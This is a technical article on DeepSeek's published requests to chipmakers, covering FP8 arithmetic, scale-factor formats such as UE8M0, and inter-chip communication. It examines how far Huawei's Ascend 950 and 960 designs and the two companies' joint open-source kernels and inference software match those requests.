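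DeepSeek worked around this by making its communication kernels as efficient as it could, partly by writing them in Nvidia's low-level instruction language, so that 20 cores were enough to use the full speed of the links. During inference, it avoided the problem by having the network cards move data directly between the chips' memories. For future chips, the engineers asked for a separate co-processor to do the copying, forwarding and adding. This would let training use all 132 cores for arithmetic instead of 112, a gain of at most 18%.

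The forwarding was necessary because an H800 cluster has two networks with different speeds. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connects eight chips at about 160 gigabytes per second in practice. Between servers, each chip has a network card for InfiniBand, a type of fast data-centre network, which carries 40 to 50 gigabytes per second. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, its numbers would have to cross the slower network eight times.

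DeepSeek worked around this by designing V3 to send each token to experts on at most four servers. The token's data crosses InfiniBand once per server, and a core there forwards it over NVLink to the chips that hold those experts. This halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic, but the cluster's wiring then restricts which experts a token can use. DeepSeek dropped the restriction in V4, after redesigning how it distributes the model across chips.

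Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek asked chipmakers to let programs treat the two networks as one. A core could then read from, write to or broadcast to any chip in the cluster with the same simple command, and the hardware would find the route. They suggested a network adapter connected to both networks, and mentioned several existing efforts to build better links, including Huawei's Unified Bus interconnect. Huawei was therefore working on the problem before the paper came out, so a unified network in a later Ascend system would be poor evidence that Huawei was acting on DeepSeek's request.

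DeepSeek's engineers also calculated how much a faster network could speed up inference. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token has about 7,000 numbers, which travel to nine experts (eight that the router picks and one that every token uses). Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, so the total is about 6 megabytes, which takes 121 microseconds to send at 50 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek alternates between two batches, so each of V3's 61 layers takes twice that long, and a user gets at most 67 tokens per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, the speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, the limit rises to about 1,200. Both limits are theoretical and ignore most other delays, and the engineers had not tested the higher one.

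#### Keeping writes in order

Another request concerns the order in which data arrives. After one chip writes numbers into another chip's memory, it sets a flag there to show that they are ready. If the flag arrives before the numbers, the receiving chip will calculate with old data.

To prevent this, the sender issues a fence, an instruction that holds back the flag until the data has arrived. The wait adds a round trip across the network. DeepSeek found in its measurements that even a tiny message takes about 3 or 4 microseconds to cross InfiniBand in one direction. The delay is small for one large transfer but serious for many small ones, and the sending thread can do little else while it waits.

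Zhao and colleagues wanted the receiving hardware to guarantee the order instead. In their proposal, Region Acquire/Release, the receiver uses a small bitmap to track the state of a chosen memory region. The sender can then send the data and the flag without pausing between them, and the receiver ensures that no program acts on the flag too early.

DeepSeek was still working around slow signals between chips in 2026. In V4's kernels, the chip that needs a token's numbers fetches them from the chip that has them. It would be more natural for the sender to deliver them as soon as they are ready, but it would then have to notify the receiver of each small delivery. *DeepSeek-V4* states that faster signals would make this method practical.

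#### How much bandwidth is enough?

In the V4 list, DeepSeek also told chipmakers when to stop adding bandwidth. When a chip calculates and transfers data at the same time, as in V4's method, the transfer adds no time if it finishes before the calculation does. Whether the transfer finishes in time depends on the ratio of arithmetic to data.

An expert in V4-Pro multiplies a token's list of *h* numbers by tables with a total of 3*hd* entries, where *d* is the expert's internal width. Each entry requires one multiplication and one addition, so the total is 6*hd* operations. The token's numbers take up *h* bytes on the way to the expert and 2*h* bytes on the way back, so the expert performs 6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d* operations per byte transferred. In V4-Pro, *d* is 3,072, which gives 6,144 operations per byte.

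A chip with a peak of 1 PFLOPS, such as the Ascend 950DT, would need about 163 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to keep up with its computation. Beyond that point, the engineers wrote, using more of the chip's area for bandwidth brings diminishing returns. The V4 rule is consistent with the 2025 calculation because it concerns how to keep a busy chip's arithmetic units working, whereas the earlier calculation concerned how fast one user could receive an answer.

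The rule also covers only the traffic between experts. In the Shenzhen institute's work on V4-Pro, this traffic took up a small part of the communication time. A designer who followed the rule too literally could build a chip with too little bandwidth for everything else.

### Errors, memory and power

DeepSeek's lists also include requests that concern the whole system more than any one calculation.

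| Problem | Requested change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error | Checksums or repeated calculations in hardware, and diagnostic tools for customers | Zhao and colleagues |
| Data from the server's main memory competes with traffic between experts | Priorities that software can set, and faster links to the main processor | Zhao and colleagues |
| Traffic between experts uses too much bandwidth | Circuits that compress numbers before sending them | Zhao and colleagues |
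| Models grow faster than the bandwidth of their memory | Memory stacked on top of the processor, or processors that take up a whole silicon wafer | Zhao and colleagues |
| A chip slows down to limit its power use when its arithmetic units, memory and network are all busy | More headroom in the power supply | *DeepSeek-V4* |

DeepSeek asked for compression circuits after failing to manage without them. Its engineers had devised LogFMT, a number format that stores values as logarithms. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, the eight-bit version gave better training accuracy than FP8. But the H800 calculates logarithms and exponentials slowly, and converting numbers during communication added 50% to 100% overhead, so DeepSeek didn't use the format.

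The V4 list also includes a change to models. Each expert applies a function called SwiGLU between its matrix multiplications. SwiGLU involves exponentials and divisions, which can leave the matrix unit idle, so the engineers proposed a simpler function that uses neither.

DeepSeek has also reduced its need for memory by redesigning its models. As a model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the main obstacle to cheaper inference is the computing, storage and bandwidth that long conversations require. V4.1-Flash shares cached results between layers and stores them in FP4. The part of its cache that covers the whole conversation takes up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's, so a million tokens need less than a gigabyte.

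### Arithmetic with eight-bit numbers

DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in FP8, which in theory doubles the speed of matrix multiplication compared with 16-bit numbers. The version it used, E4M3, has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. Its largest value is 448 and its smallest above zero is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002. Three bits for the digits give little precision, so between 256 and 448, for example, the format can represent only multiples of 32.

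#### More precise sums

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of often thousands of products. The products can be imprecise if the sum is kept precisely, because many small rounding errors partly cancel out. But DeepSeek found that the H800's matrix unit keeps the running total with only about 14 bits of precision. In a total near 10,000, the smallest possible change is 1, so adding 0.9 has no effect. In the common 32-bit format FP32, the smallest change would be about 0.001.

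In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, the engineers measured errors of up to nearly 2%. To reduce them, they stopped after every 128 products, copied the partial sum to the general-purpose units and added it to a total in FP32. This slows down the group of threads doing the copying and adding, but a second group can keep the matrix unit busy in the meantime. In tests on two smaller models with this and other precautions, the training loss (the measure of the model's error) stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* called the workaround a compromise and asked for higher precision in future chips. Zhao and colleagues specified FP32, or a precision that the user can choose.

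Others have confirmed the fault. Tests in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) found 13 fractional bits in the FP8 sums of Ada, a related generation of Nvidia chips. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) gives the same figure for Ada and Hopper, the generation that includes the H800. DeepSeek reported 14 bits in 2024 and 13 in 2025, probably because its first count included the leading digit, which floating-point formats do not store.

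Nvidia appears to have fixed the problem in Blackwell, its next generation. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* tested a B200, a Blackwell chip, and found that it added whole numbers up to 2²⁴ without error, as FP32 would. Nvidia had announced Blackwell before DeepSeek published its first list, so the published request cannot have prompted the change.

#### Scale factors inside the matrix unit

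FP8 can represent only a narrow range of values, so before converting a group of numbers, software divides them all by a scale factor that makes the largest one fit. It stores the factor so that it can undo the scaling later. If a whole table shares one factor, a single unusually large number pushes many of the others towards zero. DeepSeek therefore used a separate factor for each run of 128 activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) and for each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

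Products from different groups can't be added together until each has been multiplied by its scale factors, which the H800's matrix unit can't do. The general-purpose units did this instead when they collected a partial sum after every 128 products. Even if the matrix unit had kept more precise totals, data would still have had to move out of it for scaling.

DeepSeek's engineers asked for matrix units that accept the scale factors as input and finish the whole sum internally. The same report noted that Nvidia had announced something similar for Blackwell, so a Chinese chip with this feature might reflect DeepSeek's advice or Nvidia's example.

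#### Conversion on the way

The H800 also wastes memory traffic when it converts numbers to FP8, and DeepSeek had no full workaround. One operation stores its results in memory as 16-bit BF16 numbers. To prepare 128 of them for the next multiplication, the chip reads 256 bytes, calculates a scale factor, writes 128 bytes of FP8 back to memory, and then reads those 128 bytes again.

DeepSeek asked for chips that convert numbers while moving them from main memory into the small, fast memory inside a core. Only the first 256 of the current 512 bytes would then have to move. As an alternative, its engineers suggested putting the conversion circuits beside the high-bandwidth memory.

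V4 stores most of its experts' parameters in FP4, a shorter number format than FP8, and multiplies them by FP8 activations. Existing chips do this no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers, but *DeepSeek-V4* says that future hardware could in theory do it a third more efficiently.

### What does a UE8M0 scale factor save?

The chip also has to store and multiply by the scale factor, so the scale factor's format matters too. UE8M0 is an eight-bit format for scale factors. The name means that it is unsigned, with eight bits for the exponent and none for digits, so it can represent only powers of two, from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷.

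If the largest value in a block is 900, the exact scale factor needed to fit it within E4M3's maximum of 448 is 900 / 448, or about 2.009. UE8M0 can't represent that number. A factor of 2 would turn 900 into 450, which is slightly too large, so the factor becomes 4. The table shows the effect on three values in the block.

| Original value | With the exact factor, 2.009 | With a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
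| 900 | Stored as 448, recovered as 900 | Stored as 224, recovered as 896 |
| 500 | Stored as 256, recovered as 514 | Stored as 128, recovered as 512 |
| 0.003 | Stored as 0.00195, recovered as 0.0039 | Stored as 0, recovered as 0 |

The two larger values are stored about equally accurately, because the gaps between FP8 numbers shrink in proportion to the numbers themselves. The loss affects the smallest values. With a factor of 4, the block uses only half of the format's upper range, and values round to zero below about 0.004 instead of about 0.002. E4M3 covers 17.8 doublings, of which this block can use 16.8.

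This is nearly the worst case, because rounding up at most doubles the factor. If the largest value had been 896, a factor of exactly 2 would have worked with no loss.

Rounding the scale factor down can cause larger errors. UE8M0 comes from an open standard developed jointly by AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which calls it E8M0. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) suggests a rule that would give a factor of 2 in this example. That does no harm to 900, which becomes 448 and comes back as 896. But if the largest value were 1,000, it would also come back as 896, an error of 10%, whereas a factor of 4 would give 1,024, an error of 2.4%.

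Mishra, Stosic and colleagues at Nvidia found in *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) that the standard's rule caused problems in training and that rounding up removed them. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens this way, and its results differed from those of a 16-bit run by less than half a percent. They simulated the format on Hopper chips, so they tested only its accuracy and not its speed.

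Giving up some range lets the chip use simpler circuits. Multiplying by 2.009 requires a floating-point multiplier, while multiplying by 4 only requires adding 2 to the exponent. Stillwater's *E8M0*, a guide for programmers, describes the latter operation as a bit shift. When the chip multiplies two blocks, it can combine their factors by adding two small whole numbers. A UE8M0 factor also takes one byte instead of FP32's four, so for the standard's blocks of 32 FP8 numbers, the factors add 3% to the memory instead of 12.5%.

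According to Colfax Research, the scale factors in Nvidia's own four-bit format use some of their bits for significant digits. This makes them more accurate than scale factors without such bits, but they cover a much smaller range.

DeepSeek had already used power-of-two factors for some of V3's activations, for a reason that has little to do with circuits. The forward part of training groups these numbers along the rows of a table, while the backward part needs them grouped along the columns. Regrouping them means changing their scale factors, and with ordinary factors this would round every number a second time. A change from one power of two to another alters only the exponent, so the digits stay the same unless a number becomes too small for the format. (The first list also asked for matrix units that can read a table by columns directly.)

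Power-of-two factors also make a model easier to move between chips. A chip built for blocks of 32 can process one of DeepSeek's groups of 128 by using the same factor four times. It can do this directly only if its matrix unit accepts the factor's format.

### The August 2025 remark

DeepSeek linked the UE8M0 format to Chinese chips when it released its V3.1 model on 21 August 2025. Its WeChat announcement mentioned the format only briefly, according to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*, but DeepSeek then added a comment: "UE8M0 FP8 is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips." Chinese chip shares surged. Fortune (2025) interpreted the choice of format as a sign of resilience against US export controls.

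The comment plausibly means that DeepSeek chose the format with Chinese chips in mind. The format can't have been invented for them, because the standard was already two years old and Nvidia's Blackwell supported it. DeepSeek's stated reason on the model's download page was broader. It was to make V3.1 compatible with "microscaling data formats", the family that the standard defines. DeepSeek had trained the model with UE8M0 factors for both parameters and activations, so the model was already adjusted to the rounding that chips using the format would apply.

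Jiang pointed out in *DeepSeek's 'UE8M0 FP8' innovation seen as boost for China's AI self-sufficiency* that DeepSeek did not name a chipmaker. Analysts and industry insiders told Jiang that the change showed a new level of coordination between China's model developers and its chipmakers. Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) took DeepSeek's comment as encouragement to chipmakers and argued that investors had apparently misunderstood it.

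About a month later, Huawei announced that the Ascend 950 would support FP8, and this timing suggests that DeepSeek knew something about unreleased chips. But other Chinese chipmakers were also preparing new products, and DeepSeek could have meant several of them.

Even if DeepSeek knew about the chips in advance, that alone would not be evidence that it helped design them. Chips that were about to be released must already have been designed, so in August 2025 DeepSeek was fitting its model to them. DeepSeek's comment is consistent with a chipmaker having adopted UE8M0 earlier at DeepSeek's request, but also with the chipmaker having followed the published standard, as Nvidia did.

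## What have the two companies built together in public?

DeepSeek and Huawei have developed software for Ascend chips together and are working on a system of 128 linked Ascend 950s. DeepSeek published the software in stages between September and December 2026, so this work is the best-documented part of the relationship.

The first release came on 30 September. DeepSeek announced an Ascend version of TileLang, the language in which it writes many of its kernels, along with five libraries, in a WeChat post that DoNews mostly reproduced. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, and DeepEP moves data between chips. FlashMLA computes sparse attention, DeepSelect picks out the data a calculation needs, and TileKernels covers routine vector and memory operations. Each matches a component DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia's chips.

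In the same post, DeepSeek wrote that Huawei's team had supported the work unreservedly and that the two companies were working together on a 128-chip supernode based on the Ascend 950. In *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, 龙 called this one of DeepSeek's most direct public statements about its relationship with Huawei.

Joint work on a supernode goes further than helping a customer run its software. But a supernode consists of chips, links, circuit boards and software, and DeepSeek did not specify which of these the companies changed. They could have settled on 128 chips and tuned the traffic between them without altering the chip itself.

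The 128-chip system is much smaller than Huawei's full 8,192-chip design, but it has plenty of memory for DeepSeek's models. At 144 GB per 950DT, it has about 18 terabytes. V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which leaves the rest for users' conversations.

### How TileLang works

TileLang began as a university project. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TileLang*, introduced the language.

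Most of these researchers worked at Peking University, and the others at Microsoft Research and Imperial College London. They built TileLang on TVM, an open-source compiler. According to 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, DeepSeek later used TileLang in production and contributed its improvements to the project. DeepSeek says that most of the kernels it used to train the V4 models are written in TileLang.

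The paper's main example multiplies two tables, A and B, each with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. The program divides the result into 64 square tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, which different cores can calculate at the same time. A core's own memory is fast but far too small for the whole of A and B, so the program calculates each tile in small steps:

1. It reserves space in the core's fast memory for a 128-by-32 block of A and a 32-by-128 block of B. It also reserves space for the tile's 16,384 running totals in the registers, which are faster still.
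2. It copies the next block of A and the next block of B from main memory.
3. It multiplies the two blocks and adds the products to the running totals.
4. After 32 rounds of copying and multiplying, it writes the finished tile to main memory.

The core uses each number it copies in 128 multiplications, so it needs far less data from main memory than if it fetched two numbers for every multiplication.

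The programmer writes these steps in a form of Python, choosing the size of the blocks and the kind of memory that holds them. They also add an instruction for pipelining, in which the chip copies the next blocks while it multiplies the current ones.

The compiler divides each tile among 128 threads, so that each thread keeps 128 of the totals, and arranges the blocks in memory so that the threads' reads don't conflict. It also chooses which of the chip's instructions to use for copying and multiplying, and makes threads wait until their data has arrived. A CUDA programmer who wants top speed usually makes these decisions by hand. TileLang lets experts override the compiler.

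### What engineers still write for each chip

A good deal of the compiler's work is specific to each chip, although 雷峰网 introduced its article with the promise that one set of code can run on all of them. The article says every type of chip needs a separate "target backend", the part of the compiler that translates the program into the chip's instructions, takes account of its limits and applies suitable optimisations. For Ascend, the backend uses the instructions of Ascend C, Huawei's low-level programming language.

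The short line that multiplies two blocks also depends on chip-specific code, so an Ascend version needs its own. Wang and colleagues explain that the line uses Nvidia's CUTLASS library on Nvidia chips and can use handwritten code on AMD chips.

DeepSeek claims in its post that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a corresponding high-performance implementation on Ascend. This wording suggests that DeepSeek often writes a second version of a kernel instead of compiling the same one twice. Users of the libraries may not notice the difference. The same Python commands in TileKernels work on both makers' chips, and the program selects the right version as it runs, according to 网易智能's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件，联手华为优化128卡超节点* (2026).

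Communication between chips also needs its own code. Nvidia and Huawei have different libraries for combining corrections across a cluster, and 雷峰网 warned that a small mistake in switching from one to the other could ruin a training run without a visible error.

### Is TileLang simpler than CUDA?

DeepSeek claims that TileLang has "a simpler programming model" than CUDA, AsiaOne reported. The matrix example supports this, because the programmer doesn't make most of the decisions about threads and timing. 雷峰网 compared more than 500 lines of CUDA with just over 30 of TileLang. That comparison favors TileLang, because it doesn't count the library code that the TileLang program relies on, and a CUDA programmer can call a library too.

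Neither source measured how long programmers took to write a correct, fast kernel in each language. The benchmarks on TileLang's download page measure speed on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but not on any Ascend chip.

An earlier version of TileLang for Huawei's chips provides better evidence about Ascend. It offers two ways of programming. The table summarises the differences described in *CANNBot技能-TileLang编程模式指南*, a guide on CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers.

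| Decision | Developer mode | Expert mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where to keep each block | Programmer picks a general type of memory, as on a GPU | Programmer names the exact memory on the Ascend chip |
| Whether a matrix core or a vector core does a step | Compiler | Programmer |
| When cores must wait for one another | Compiler | Programmer |

The guide recommends Developer mode for most kernels and Expert mode for the highest performance. xLLM, an inference project from the Chinese retailer JD.com, uses Expert mode by default for its Ascend kernels and allows Developer mode only in simple cases, giving up much of the convenience for control. DeepSeek's version for the 950 may need less manual work, but xLLM's choice is a reason to doubt that Ascend kernels can be both easy to write and as fast as possible.

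For a team that has already bought Ascend chips, the relevant alternatives are Ascend C and an Ascend version of Triton, OpenAI's kernel language, rather than CUDA. Huawei released its version of Triton as open-source software, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*.

### How DeepEP moves tokens

DeepEP handles the traffic between experts on different chips. This traffic cannot be scheduled far ahead because the router chooses a token's experts only when the token reaches their layer.

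DeepEP's dispatch operation sends tokens to their experts. Each receiving chip groups the tokens by expert, so each expert can process all its tokens in one large multiplication. The combine operation then returns the results and adds them, giving more weight to the experts that the router scored higher.

In September, dispatch on Ascend reached 90% to 95% of the links' physical bandwidth with experts spread over up to 32 chips, according to 网易智能. DeepSeek was still optimising larger dispatches and the combine operation. Combining can be harder because V3's results took up twice as many bytes as the tokens sent out.

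*DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) gave the same range for 8 to 32 chips after an update in late November. High efficiency on 32 chips may not carry over to 128, because more of the traffic may have to share the same links.

### Serving V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its inference service, on 20 October. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported that it works with chips from Nvidia and Huawei. On 1 December, DeepSeek added the production code that serves V4.1 Flash on Ascend, including its methods for managing memory and scheduling requests.

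It also published results from a machine called the 950DT-PC16 UBL128. The name suggests it is the 128-chip system the companies had announced in September. The results cover two hours of real traffic, in which requests averaged 98,440 tokens.

DeepSeek compared them with figures for an unnamed competitor. 赵 identified the competitor as probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepInfer's hardware requirements list the Blackwell generation. The first three rows below come from 赵 and 东方财富网's *华为昇腾概念股14股涨停 开源代码推动市场反应* (2026). The last two are 赵's figures for FlashMLA, which name the B200.

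| Measure | Ascend 950 | Competitor | Ascend relative to competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Speed of one answer | 138 tokens per second | About 239 | 58% |
| Revenue per chip per hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |
| Sparse attention in prefill | 425 TFLOPS | 1,350 TFLOPS | 31% |
| Sparse attention in decode | 372 TFLOPS | 1,024 TFLOPS | 36% |

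A TFLOPS is a thousandth of a PFLOPS. The revenue figure assumes DeepSeek's off-peak prices and, according to 赵, a load of 80%. It leaves out the cost of the chip and its electricity. If users were charged the same prices, an Ascend chip would have to cost about 37% as much to buy and run as its competitor to earn the same return.

The comparison may also be uneven. 凤凰网 reported that DeepSeek took the competitor's figures from public benchmarks, so the two chips may not have handled the same requests.

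The Ascend results depend heavily on the cache. The machine already had stored results for 97.2% of the input tokens, often because a user or program had sent the same text before. 凤凰网 reported prefill rates of 26,030 tokens per second per chip excluding cached tokens and 929,600 including them. The second number is the first divided by 2.8%, the share of tokens the chips still had to process.

An average request therefore contained only about 2,800 new tokens, which one chip could process in about a tenth of a second at the full rate. Without the cache, the same request would take one chip nearly four seconds. Another company could run the same code on the same machine and get much worse results if its users' requests rarely repeated earlier text.

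### What the code shows about the hardware

Programmers write workarounds where a chip makes an operation slow or awkward, so their code can help an engineer find the chip's weaknesses. In the 910 series, for example, matrix cores and vector cores exchange data through the chip's main memory or a shared cache, according to TileLang's guide to its earlier Ascend version. The compiler has to split a kernel into two parts, one for each kind of core, and make them wait for each other.

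This would create heavy data traffic for a method like the one DeepSeek used to train V3, which moved partial sums out of the matrix unit after every 128 products. For a 128-by-128 tile with sums of 7,168 products, the cores would exchange 56 sets of partial sums. Writing and rereading them in FP32 would move about 7.3 MB, four times as much as the one-byte inputs. A programmer can reduce the traffic by scaling less often, but this loses some accuracy. A chip designer could add a direct path between the cores, or let the matrix unit apply the scale factors itself, as DeepSeek had publicly requested.

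SGLang, an open-source inference project, made its own version of DeepEP for the 384-chip supernode. In its tests, the chips sent tokens to experts as eight-bit whole numbers (INT8). This was another workaround, almost certainly needed because the 910C does not support FP8. Whole numbers are evenly spaced, so they represent a mixture of very large and very small values less accurately than FP8 does. Anyone running DeepSeek's models on a 910C would have this problem, so Huawei could have learned of it without a request from DeepSeek.

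DeepEP provides more specific evidence of exchange between the companies. For its September tests, DeepSeek used a proof-of-concept hardware development kit from Huawei and extra manual settings that were not publicly available. According to 网易智能, DeepEP's documentation states that the commercial kit for Huawei's Atlas 850E will include the configuration needed for full bandwidth. Huawei was giving DeepSeek early access to its equipment, and other customers should eventually get the same speeds. However, Huawei may have planned to include that configuration without any request from DeepSeek, and including it does not alter the chip's circuits.

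Better software can no longer speed up FlashMLA much. In September, it reached up to 95% of the Ascend 950's theoretical peak in prefill and 83% in decode. After the November update, 赵 reported 98.5% and 86.1%. Combined with the speeds in the table, both percentages imply a peak of roughly 430 TFLOPS, less than half of the chip's advertised FP8 rate, so the kernel probably does its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers.

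Even perfect software could make the prefill kernel only about 1.5% faster at that precision. To make it much faster, DeepSeek would have to change its model, use lower-precision numbers or get a chip with more computing power. These measurements could give Huawei a precise reason to change the 970, though they came too late to influence the 960DT.

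## Which of DeepSeek's requests appear in Ascend chips?

Half of DeepSeek's main published requests at least partly match features Huawei has disclosed for the Ascend 950 and 960. The clearest matches are a matrix unit that handles scale factors and a separate unit for communication. But Huawei probably settled the main design of the 950 before DeepSeek published its first list in December 2024, and had begun work on several of the matching features years earlier. DeepSeek had a better chance to influence the 960 and has an even better chance with the 970, but Huawei has disclosed much less about those chips.

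### Cores and conversion circuits

Lockwood's reference notes on AI hardware summarise Huawei's white paper on the design shared by the 950PR and the 950DT. Each chip has two dies (pieces of silicon) for calculation and two for input and output. The calculation dies have up to 36 matrix cores, which do the large multiplications, and twice as many vector cores, which do most other arithmetic. Huawei sells the 950PR with only 32 or 28 matrix cores in use, so its peak FP8 rate is 919 or 804 TFLOPS, below the 1 PFLOPS on the roadmap.

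Huawei's programming guide *NPU Architecture Version 351x* describes a direct path from a matrix core's output to the vector cores' fast memory. The older 910 series lacks this path. The guide does not name the chip it covers, but the chip's number formats, thread hardware and 128-byte memory accesses fit Huawei's description of the 950.

This path could let a program use DeepSeek's V3 training method without sending every partial sum through main memory. DeepSeek had asked for a matrix unit that makes such transfers unnecessary.

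The guide also describes FixPipe, a circuit beside the matrix core that can convert results to FP8 or other formats as they leave the core. DeepSeek had asked for conversion at a different point, while numbers travel from main memory into a core. FixPipe saves the same memory traffic only if the numbers come straight from a matrix multiplication rather than from a vector core. The guide doesn't mention whether FixPipe can calculate a separate scale factor for each group of 128 numbers, as DeepSeek's method requires.

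FixPipe can also apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU uses no exponentials or divisions, so it is the kind of easily computed function that *DeepSeek-V4* proposed for future models. If DeepSeek made that change, the hardware might do part of the work with almost no overhead.

### Number formats

In his September 2025 speech, Xu said the 950 would support FP8, MXFP8 and MXFP4. The two MX formats come from the open standard that uses UE8M0 scale factors. Xu stated the same peak rate for MXFP8 as for plain FP8. The chip could hardly reach that rate if its vector cores had to apply the scale factors, so the matrix core almost certainly applies them, as DeepSeek had requested. The programmers' guide lists FP8 for the matrix core but not the MX formats, so this conclusion is based on the speech and Lockwood's summary.

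DeepSeek's other main request about arithmetic was for more precise sums. Huawei's descriptions of the 950 don't give the precision at which it adds FP8 products. The matrix core's 32-bit inputs and outputs don't settle the question, because a chip can add at low precision and then store the total in a longer format.

#### HiF8

Huawei has also developed its own eight-bit format, HiF8, to deal with FP8's narrow range. HiF8 covers a wider range by using fewer bits for the digits of very large and very small numbers. Numbers from 1/8 up to 16 have three bits for their digits, and those furthest from 1 have only one. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the format's range at 38 doublings, close to the 40 of a common 16-bit format. The version of FP8 that DeepSeek uses covers about 18.

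The table applies HiF8 to the three values from the earlier example of a UE8M0 scale factor.

| Original value | FP8 with a scale factor of 4 | HiF8 without a scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 896 | 1,024 |
| 500 | 512 | 512 |
| 0.003 | 0 | 0.0029 |

HiF8 keeps the smallest value, which FP8 loses, but represents the largest less accurately. Software can reduce that error by first scaling the whole table so that most values are near 1.

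Luo and colleagues wrote that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, launched the HiF8 project in 2021 because its architects expected low-precision arithmetic to become important. Huawei published the format in September 2024, three months before DeepSeek's first list, so DeepSeek can't have given Huawei the idea of training in eight bits.

#### HiF4

Xu promised that the 960 would add HiF4, a four-bit format for groups of 64 numbers. Each number has a sign and a size from 0 to 1.75, in steps of 0.25. One scale factor applies to the whole group, and two further levels of factors can each double the numbers in smaller parts of it. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) gives the maximum size before the group's scale factor is applied as 7, which is 1.75 × 2 × 2.

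HiF4's group size of 64 suits Huawei's circuits. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) explains that each processing element in the matrix core takes in 256 bits, or 64 four-bit numbers, at a time. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses groups of 16, so the same element would have to handle four groups, with a floating-point multiplication for each group's scale factor, while HiF4 needs only one such multiplication. The paper cites an estimate that this saves about 10% of the power, but it makes no such claim against MXFP4, whose power-of-two scale factors need no multiplier.

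Neither the standard's blocks of 32 nor Huawei's groups of 64 match the groups of 128 that DeepSeek used for V3.

### Finer memory access and threads

Two of the 950's most useful changes don't appear in DeepSeek's published lists. One is that the chip can read memory in pieces of 128 bytes, down from 512. This helps when a program needs small items scattered across memory, because the older chip had to move 512 bytes to fetch an item of 128.

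DeepSeek's sparse attention reads small items scattered across memory. In V4, the software compresses each group of neighbouring tokens into one cache entry. For every new token, it scores these entries and picks the most relevant, which can be far apart in memory. However, Xu announced the finer memory access 11 days before DeepSeek released its first model with sparse attention. Huawei designed the 950PR partly for recommendation systems, which also look up small items all over memory.

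The other change is a second way to program the vector cores. Older Ascend chips used SIMD, in which one instruction processes a whole block of numbers. The 950 adds SIMT, which Nvidia's GPUs also use, in which many threads follow the same instructions but each can work on data at a different address. According to Huawei's guide, programmers can run up to 2,048 threads on a vector core with 16 registers (small units of fast storage) each, or up to 256 threads with 127 each.

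SIMT should make CUDA kernels easier to rewrite for Ascend. DeepSeek would benefit, but so would every other customer with code written for Nvidia chips.

### UnifiedBus and the communication unit

DeepSeek wanted programs to treat all the chips in a cluster as one network. Huawei addresses this with UnifiedBus, a protocol that connects accelerators, ordinary processors and storage. Xu said that research on it began in 2019, four years before Liang founded DeepSeek. The 384-chip supernode uses the first version, and the 950 uses the second, whose specification Huawei published in September 2025.

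Each 950 has 72 lanes for these links, according to Lockwood. At 112 gigabits per second per lane, they carry about 1 terabyte per second in each direction, or 2 terabytes per second in total. Customers get this bandwidth only in a supernode. The Atlas 350, a plug-in card with a 950PR, has a total of 318 gigabytes per second when four cards are linked.

Huawei's *Product Features*, a web page on the 950 supernode, lists 256 terabytes of shared memory addresses, which let a chip read or write another chip's memory directly. That is enough for the 147 terabytes of accelerator memory in the 1,024-chip version, but not for the 1,152 terabytes in the full 8,192-chip design. Customers can connect supernodes with UBoE, which carries UnifiedBus over Ethernet switches, or RoCE, an older industry protocol. The design therefore meets DeepSeek's request within a supernode but only partly across a cluster.

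#### A separate unit for communication

DeepSeek had also asked for a co-processor to take over communication. Huawei's developer document *Communication Engine* describes one on the Atlas 350, called the Collective Communication Unit (CCU). A host processor loads a list of instructions into the CCU, which then moves data between chips and leaves the vector cores mostly free. The CCU supports only a limited number of communicators, which are groups of chips that exchange data.

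The document covers standard operations, so it doesn't establish that the CCU can send tokens to experts the way DeepEP does. The problem was also less serious on Ascend because its matrix cores are separate from its vector cores, whereas communication on an Nvidia chip ties up cores that contain matrix units. Huawei's previous generation of chips could already communicate without using either kind of core, but a high fixed overhead made that method slow for small transfers. The CCU therefore improves on Huawei's earlier work as well as matching DeepSeek's request.

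#### More bandwidth than DeepSeek recommends

Huawei's chips go against DeepSeek's advice on bandwidth. The 950DT has about six times as much as it needs according to the formula in *DeepSeek-V4*.

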